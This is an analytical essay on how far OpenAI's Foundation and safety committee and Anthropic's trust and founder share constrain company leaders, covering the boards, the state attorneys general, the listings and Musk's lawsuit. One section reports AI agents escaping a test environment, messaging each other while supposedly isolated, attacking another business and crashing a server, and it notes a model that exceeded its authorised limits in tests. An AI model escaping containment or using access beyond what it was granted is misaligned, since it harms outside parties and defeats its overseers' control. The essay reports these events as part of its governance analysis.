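| 1. Adopted early | Largely: OpenAI was a charity before it had a product | Unchanged | No: leaders negotiated it when the company was worth about $500 billion |
| 2. Limits the leaders | Yes: directors could dismiss the chief executive | Yes, but for only five days | Yes, though dismissal has reportedly become harder |
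| 3. Covers the feared acts | Yes: directors controlled the whole business | Directors used only their power of dismissal | Launches and safety practices, but not racing in general |
| 4. Leaders don't choose or remove the guardians | Partly: founders sat on the board | No: staff and investors forced most directors out on Altman's behalf | Partly: Altman is one of 11 directors who choose their successors |
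| 5. Guardians can act | Full legal power, poor information | They could start a dispute but not win it | Power over launches, but no known staff for oversight |
| 6. Leaders don't control release | Partly: founders came to hold half the seats | Untested | Largely: Foundation directors decide, after notice to an attorney general |
| 7. Survives threats to leave | Unknown | No | Unknown |

OpenAI's current structure protects best against a premature launch. It offers poor protection against a race with rivals, because Group's directors may weigh the mission against profit when they decide on budgets, computing power and staff. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the stricter duty extends.

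### Nine directors on two boards

At the time of the recapitalisation, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on Group's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the new rules, the Foundation appointed a second director who was not on Group's board on 9 September 2026. He was Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

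The Foundation's main power over Group is to replace Group's directors, but the nine people who sit on both boards would have to use it against themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

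OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". This is a serious argument, because guardians who sit on Group's board see the company's plans early, unlike the directors who didn't know about ChatGPT before its launch. But an observer's seat can give guardians the same information without making them loyal to Group as well. Kolter already has such a seat and a right to everything Group's directors receive.

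Group's directors have reportedly also made it harder to dismiss Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this finding to David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive, but now two-thirds of Group's nonemployee directors must agree. If the nine shared directors are Group's whole board, eight of them are not employees, so any three could block his dismissal. The Foundation could get around this rule by first replacing Group's directors, but most of its own directors would have to vote themselves or their colleagues off Group's board.

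The new rule might prevent another hasty dismissal, and some investors would want it for that reason. But it binds the chief executive less than the old rule did. OpenAI's leaders had seen a small majority dismiss one of them, and the next version of the rules protected him from that happening again.

### A key that the company did not hand out

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI's founders did not choose these officials as guardians, and the company's staff cannot force either of them out by threatening to resign.

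Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI still has guardians because it started as a charity and can't easily discard them, whereas Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose theirs deliberately. Fried and Reiter probably understate the founders' intentions, since the founders chose a charity to keep the work free of profit motives. But there is little sign that the founders expected that a state official might refuse to let them change their minds.

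The events of 2024 and 2025 otherwise fit the Ulysses story well. People who had placed their work under a charity's control later asked to be released, and someone they had not appointed refused part of the request. That refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's original choice had some binding force. But today's leaders kept the nonprofit in control only after trying to end that control, so the refusal doesn't show that they are binding themselves.

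The attorneys general also secured written undertakings. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out the main ones in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI:

- Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
- Senior Group executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
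- Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for Group or weaker Class N rights.
- Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

The notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate a change, with outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, but does not let him veto it. To stop the change, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, and that their consent depended on OpenAI meeting the conditions.

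The memorandum also leaves it to the Foundation's directors to decide whether to ever give up the Class N shares. Nine of those directors serve on Group's board, so the people who could start that process include the chief executive and others who help run the business. They would still have to justify giving up the shares as consistent with their duty to the charity.

Attorneys general face temptations too. California's first condition was that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum mentions the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings. OpenAI must give the same 21 days' notice to move its headquarters as to abandon its mission. An official who wants OpenAI to prosper in California may hesitate to restrain it, but gains far less from a rushed launch than a stockholder does.

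Oversight by the attorneys general is also too slow for many of the decisions founders might fear. An attorney general can study a merger for three weeks, but is unlikely to hear of a questionable training run in time to stop it. Delaware did require Group to follow the principles in OpenAI's Charter, including its promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in Group's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

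The attorneys general can therefore protect OpenAI's structure better than they can supervise the company. OpenAI depends on the Safety and Security Committee to oversee individual launches and training decisions.

### Who stopped the training in 2026?

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its other requests, for information, had caused delays too. He said it had met no pushback. This partly answers Weissman's complaint, but a short delay is a much milder step than dismissing the chief executive.

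But the public does not know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what OpenAI lost by waiting. Executives might accept a week's delay but resist one that let a rival launch first. Kolter was also testifying at a trial in which OpenAI wanted to show that its nonprofit was in charge.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, was a harder case. In May, staff had noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June, employees who linked suspicious activity to the test advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

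Someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any of these occasions. The safety committee's remit covers model development as well as launches, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to oversight. The committee's members work part-time, so they depend heavily on what executives choose to report.

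OpenAI then held back several times. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and steps to slow training, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

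The public evidence suggests that what happened in August was mainly management's doing. OpenAI had already paused some work on an earlier model, Astra, as the model approached a critical level of cyber capability. The company defines that level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote and can change. It had promised to update the policy before any model reached the critical level, but it classed Astra as critical without doing so. Executives were therefore deciding on safeguards as they went, instead of following rules set by an earlier, calmer management.

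Prudence and self-interest both favoured a pause, so a company with no foundation above it could have paused too. OpenAI's systems had attacked another business, the victim had gone to the police, and more incidents would have put customers and a stock-market listing at risk.

The structure may still have had an effect that outsiders can't see. Executives who expect the committee to reject a model have reason to withdraw it first, which leaves no refusal on the record. This could be why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but the committee could also have ordered it, or executives could have agreed that the model was not ready. Poor test results are consistent with all three explanations.

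Only a disagreement between executives and the committee would show which explanation is right. If executives wanted to resume training and the committee kept the pause in place, the structure would clearly be binding them. OpenAI Group could help by stating in its annual report which delays the committee ordered and whether executives had opposed them. Without such evidence, the 2026 pauses show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop but don't show whether they had to.

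### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce what he described as its original promise. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked a federal court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that a nonprofit board still ran the company.

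On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

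The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a duty to the nonprofit's mission. The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate the restructuring, but it shows how little a founder can rely on a fellow founder to enforce a shared promise. Musk had only three years to bring a claim over the charity's purpose, and the jury found that he had known of the relevant conduct by 2021. He had also started a rival AI company by the time he sued, which gave him his own reasons to want OpenAI weakened. For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders most likely to hold the nonprofit to its purpose.

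### The planned listing

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Brockman later told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company would be ready in 2027, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports. OpenAI was also seeking about $30 billion from private investors, partly in case the listing was delayed.

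A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds the Class N shares, and Group generally needs its approval to create other shares that vote on directors. Public stockholders would also be too scattered to easily use their limited power to remove directors.

A stock market listing could matter more for its financial effects than for its effect on votes. Employees would be able to sell their shares more easily, so some might have less need to stay. The daily share price would also show all of them how much money a safety decision, such as a delay, had cost them. But a company with large cash reserves depends less on any single funder, so investors might find it harder to demand changes as SoftBank did.

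Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contractual power over safety decisions would survive a public listing. California requires OpenAI to send it any material amendments to the contract and to give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not let the attorney general veto either. Investors who wanted faster launches could press for a narrower definition of "safety and security" without changing the Foundation's voting rights.

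## Does Anthropic's structure bind its founders?

In 2023 Anthropic's founders created a trust that would come to elect most of the company's directors. Three years later they gave themselves most of the votes on nearly everything else. Shortly before the listing in November 2026, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats without the founders' agreement, but now it can fill only three. It needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control to fill the fourth, whose holder would cast the deciding vote in any split between the trust's side and the founders' side.

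### How the trust gained a majority

Anthropic wrote of its public benefit status that "we didn't feel it was enough" for the problems it expected advanced AI to bring. The founders therefore gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of stock, called Class T, which changed who elects the directors.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Linking the schedule to fundraising was clever because large investments, which might tempt the founders, would also bring the trust closer to electing a majority of the board.

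The trustees also receive advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares as examples. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors but does not let them veto the action.

Directors appointed by Anthropic's trust could outvote the rest of the board for less than six weeks. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that these directors now made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. According to loops, his seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors from the trust and three from stockholders. The charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

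Outsiders could not be sure who all the trust's appointees were. By a process of elimination, loops concluded that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, was one of them. Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. If he was right, the trust-appointed majority meant to check Anthropic's founders included one of them.

The trust has never had the power to dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to persuade the directors it elects to do so, or replace them with people who will. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust was then far from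 controlling a majority of board seats. Once it could elect four of the seven directors, those four would have had the votes to dismiss the chief executive.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect new ones, so the founders have no formal vote on who joins. The short terms are a weakness because a trustee who annoys her colleagues can lose her seat within a year. Rogoff recommended long or overlapping terms for central bankers. There may also be rules that Anthropic hasn't described, since loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that seems to cover the trust's share was public in early October.

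Membership has changed quickly. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. By late October he was no longer among the four trustees whom Lichtenberg listed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security;
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
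- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI systems, although Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Their backgrounds matter less because the trustees' main job is to choose directors rather than judge each model, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. But they also have to notice when their directors are too lenient, which is difficult without technical advice of their own.

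The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, holds 9,410 shares as part of his compensation. A charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and Liddell has a proposed purchase of $3 million. Hastings could not spend the charitable fund's gains on himself, and the other sums are tiny compared with a founder's billions. Still, Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, may gain a little if a model launches on time.

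### The original failsafe

Anthropic's original release clause allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders, whose size Anthropic did not disclose, to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers, who described it as "a kind of modest experiment", called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions. They explained in the Harvard Law School Forum article that the required majority would grow over time because people would learn from experience and the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful.

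There is a good case for such a clause. Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did. A required majority that starts low and rises also lets a company correct early mistakes before the stakes are highest. Parfit's example of the nobleman suggests the opposite schedule, with rules that become easier to undo as the people who made them change, but it does not involve a danger that grows every year, as AI does.

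The failsafe bound the founders more tightly than it bound the investors, because the founders owned too little of the company to undo the trust alone, while investors with enough shares could undo it whenever they agreed. Anthropic had in effect moved that power to people who might be at least as tempted by profit as the founders, which is consistent with the relocation objection. But a large supermajority of them would have had to agree in public, which would have taken time and attracted attention.

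The clause was not in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. As of early October, loops found, the company could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares under the certificate only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any override must have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

### Five classes of stock

The listing divided Anthropic's stock into five classes. Anthropic describes them on the cover of its registration statement, and Lichtenberg adds some details.

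| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's control | No |
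| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with one restriction | No |

When the plan leaked, The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power* pointed out that the founders had never had extra votes before. Each founder was due to own about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, which would have given the seven a combined 22% or so of the general votes. The single Class F share raises that to about 61%.

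No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can decide how the share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't form a majority, the share generally votes the way Class A holders do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the power himself.

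This gives the founders some protection from one another. If Dario Amodei alone came to care more about revenue, he would need three colleagues to agree. But a temptation strong enough to sway one founder could well sway four, because the seven have worked together for years, two of them are siblings, and their stakes are almost equal.

The Class F share eventually lapses, but founder control could continue for about 18 months after most of the founders have left. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus sets a 450-day period that begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. When that period ends, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it.

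The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If so, the structure will restrict the founders' successors more than the founders, which is close to what Seip told Elster about politics. A future chief executive will face the same trust without half of the general votes on her side.

### The seventh seat

The listing also changed who fills the board. The figures for early October come from loops, and those for the new board come from the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

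| Who fills the seats | Early October 2026 | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one empty) | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common stockholders | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Preferred stockholders (earlier investors) | 1 | 0 |

Outside investors lost their reserved seat, and the founders gained control of a third seat. The trust nominally kept four seats, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director, and the Associated Press expects the founders to control that committee.

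Suppose the trust wants to replace the chief executive because he keeps launching models too early. Its three directors vote for dismissal and the founders' three vote against, so the seventh director decides. If she sides with the founders, the trust can't replace her without the committee's permission. The law professor Stavros Gadinis similarly told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

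One can defend this as a fair compromise. Companies in a commercial dispute often choose one arbitrator each and require agreement on a third, so neither side controls the result. The founders can't install the seventh director without the trust's nomination, and a director whom neither side can easily remove may be more independent than one who owes her seat to either.

But if the two sides fail to agree, the trust loses more than the founders do. Executives can usually train and launch models unless the board stops them, and a three-to-three vote doesn't stop them. The trust therefore needs the seat filled, while the founders can keep rejecting nominees. An empty seat would favour the founders even more if the old rule that lets the chief executive break ties survived the listing, but it is unclear whether it did.

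Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. That committee can reject the trust's nominee.

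### Who can undo the trust now?

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders release themselves from the trust as long as their staff agree. He writes that "with the employees they can overrule" it.

The public evidence fits his reading but doesn't confirm it. The cover of the registration statement doesn't list the "certain limited matters" on which employees' Class E stock votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that this stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Neither description includes changes to the trust. Overruling the trust could also mean something narrower than abolishing it, such as settling one disputed decision.

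It is also uncertain whether the old failsafe survives. Libnanews reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but does not give them. Anthropic's filing provides for the possibility that the share disappears. The company told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and directors would still have to follow the public benefit purpose. Some way of ending the trust's power therefore seems to remain, but it is unclear who can use it.

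The Class F share could matter a great deal to whether the structure binds the founders. The table gives the proportion of everyone else's votes that the founders would need to change the trust, assuming that stockholders can still change it by a supermajority, that the Class F share counts in the vote, and that the founders vote together.

| Majority required | With the Class F share | Without it |
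|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 14% | 57% |
| 75% | 35% | 68% |
| 85% | 61% | 81% |

Under these assumptions, investors could never abolish the trust over the founders' objections, which is a gain for the mission. But the founders' votes would also bring them much closer to abolishing it themselves. With a two-thirds rule, they would need only one in seven of the remaining votes.

If the decision rests with employees instead, they might not protect the trust. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own stock that could lose value if a launch were delayed, and the founders are their managers. But many employees joined because they care about safety, and they would know better than any investor whether the trustees had a point. A staff vote would be a real obstacle if the founders' plans alarmed the company's researchers,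 but it would do little to stop a launch that staff wanted too.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic tells investors that the seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The case for their extra votes is that, without them, public investors would choose three directors and decide most stockholder votes. Those investors might push for faster launches, or accept a high bid from a buyer who did not care about safety. A buyer can't get past the Class F share by purchasing Class A stock, however much it pays. Founders can hold back a profitable model without fearing that stockholders will vote them out.

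All of this assumes the founders will want to hold back. Their extra votes protect reckless decisions as well as cautious ones, much as Page's and Brin's did at Google. According to Mowshowitz, the filing puts AI systems that improve AI at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build them. If the founders pursue that plan too quickly, their votes will protect them from stockholders who object.

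The trust already gave the company much of this protection. Under Delaware law a merger ordinarily needs the board's approval, and even a buyer of every ordinary share could not have replaced four of the directors. The Class F share mainly adds control over the other three seats and over general stockholder votes. It may also keep investors from undoing the trust.

Anthropic could have had those benefits by giving the 50.1% to the trust. Investors and buyers would have been just as powerless, and the founders would have had to persuade people with no money at stake. There are respectable reasons against doing this. The trustees know much less about AI than the founders do, and guardians with that much power might do too much, as Fried and Reiter fear. Investors might also have refused to buy the stock. But these are reasons to trust the founders' judgment over independent guardians' judgment,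 and a founder who feared her own future judgment would want the opposite.

The Class F share therefore looks like entrenchment wherever the trust can't check the founders. The trust still provides some check, because three directors don't owe their seats to the founders. These directors can question executives, ask for test results and vote against a launch. They can also resign in public, which would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. The founders would face none of these obstacles under an ordinary dual-class structure. But the trust can't win if the founders are determined and the seventh director agrees with them.

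### The pledge to give away 80%

A founder with less money at stake has less reason to rush, so the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock could make up for some of this. If they keep the pledge, they will still have about $30 billion of stock at the offer price, or more than $4 billion each. If the share price doubled, each of them would still gain more than $4 billion.

The pledge could even create a new temptation. A founder who believes her donations will save many lives has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price, and she may find it harder to resist than greed because acting on it feels virtuous.

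Probably no one could force the founders to keep the pledge. The Associated Press describes it without naming a recipient, a deadline or anyone with a right to demand the money. American courts generally won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, although some make exceptions for charities, particularly ones that have relied on the promise. Until a founder transfers the stock, the pledge therefore depends mainly on the founder's conscience and concern for reputation.

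Dario Amodei has probably donated some of his stock already. Financial Express reports that he can vote 4,621,120 shares held by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors permanently give up the money but can recommend how to spend it. If he donated those shares, he gave up their value but kept the right to vote them. They equal about 2% of his total holding, though he may have donated other shares without keeping the votes.

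The founders' pledge to give away money doesn't much reduce their control of the company. Lichtenberg notes that each founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock. If all seven gave away 80% of their stock along with its votes, their combined voting power would fall only from about 61% to about 52%. The pledge weakens the financial motive for abandoning the mission, but it doesn't address other motives, such as rivalry or overconfidence, and leaves the founders free to act on them.

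Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund holds Class N stock, which carries no general voting rights, so it can't restrain the founders.

### The seven features, before and after

| Feature | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopted early | Partly: the trust dates from 2023, but it had no majority until 2026 | The founders added their extra votes when the company was worth over $1 trillion |
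| 2. Limits the founders | Yes: the trust could elect four of seven directors | Partly: the founders can probably block its choice for the deciding seat |
| 3. Covers the feared acts | Only through directors | Unchanged |
| 4. Founders don't choose or remove the guardians | Largely: trustees elect one another | Largely for trustees, but not for the seventh director |
| 5. Guardians can act | Notice of some major actions, but little expertise in AI safety | Similar, with one fewer director they can replace alone |
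| 6. Founders don't control release | Largely: they needed many investors' votes | Unclear: they may need only their employees |
| 7. Survives threats to leave | Unknown | Unknown |

Before the listing, the trust came fairly close to binding the founders, although it was slow to act and investors could undo it. Now it restrains them only if the seventh director is willing to vote against them. It remains unclear whether its terms allow the founders to release themselves from it.

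Neither version covers launches and training runs well. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the known powers of Anthropic's trust are over who sits on the board. A director elected this month may need a year to change how a company tests its models.

Anthropic's finances are mixed evidence about how well the structure would survive outside pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has $131 billion on hand, so no single investor can easily leave it short of money by withholding funds. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Like the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, those contracts make restraint more expensive later. A trustee who wanted to halt a product in 2028 would have to consider how Anthropic could then pay for its data centres.

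### A promise on listing day, and the trust's silence

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". The structure makes this promise more believable for pressure from stockholders, because they can't outvote the founders. It protects the company much less from pressure by governments, customers, suppliers or staff, because they can make demands without a vote.

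Nobody has a strong means of enforcing the promise if Amodei breaks it. The public can't sue over a neglected mission, and most stockholders are more likely to complain about too little profit than too little caution. The trust can replace three directors. Gadinis puts some hope in publicity, since a listed company has to disclose more and answer more questions. That may help if outsiders can tell when the company has broken the promise.

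Like Israel's remark about not being "railroaded," his promise also covers only pressure from other people. It wouldn't apply if the founders themselves came to want a faster launch.

No public record shows the trust opposing Anthropic's management. For example, it did not publicly object in February 2026, when the company dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. The trustees may have objected privately, or executives may have abandoned plans they expected the trust to resist. The trustees may also have agreed with management or paid little attention.

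A simple calculation suggests that the lack of public clashes between the trust and management is weak evidence that the trust is passive. Suppose an effective trust would have a 10% chance of clashing publicly with management in any given year, while a passive trust never would. An effective trust would then have about a 73% chance of getting through its first three years without a public clash. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should lower her estimate that the trust is effective from 50% to about 42%. The silence is even less informative because the trust lacked a majority for nearly all of that period.

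The change to the seventh seat may be more revealing. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a vote on any charter amendment that weakens its special rights, so the trustees probably had to approve the new arrangement. They may have thought the mission safer with the founders in charge than with public investors, or received something in return. An unpublished agreement may also have already restricted their choice of directors. But if they were free to refuse, they gave up their power to outvote the founders when the company was about to become worth $2 trillion.
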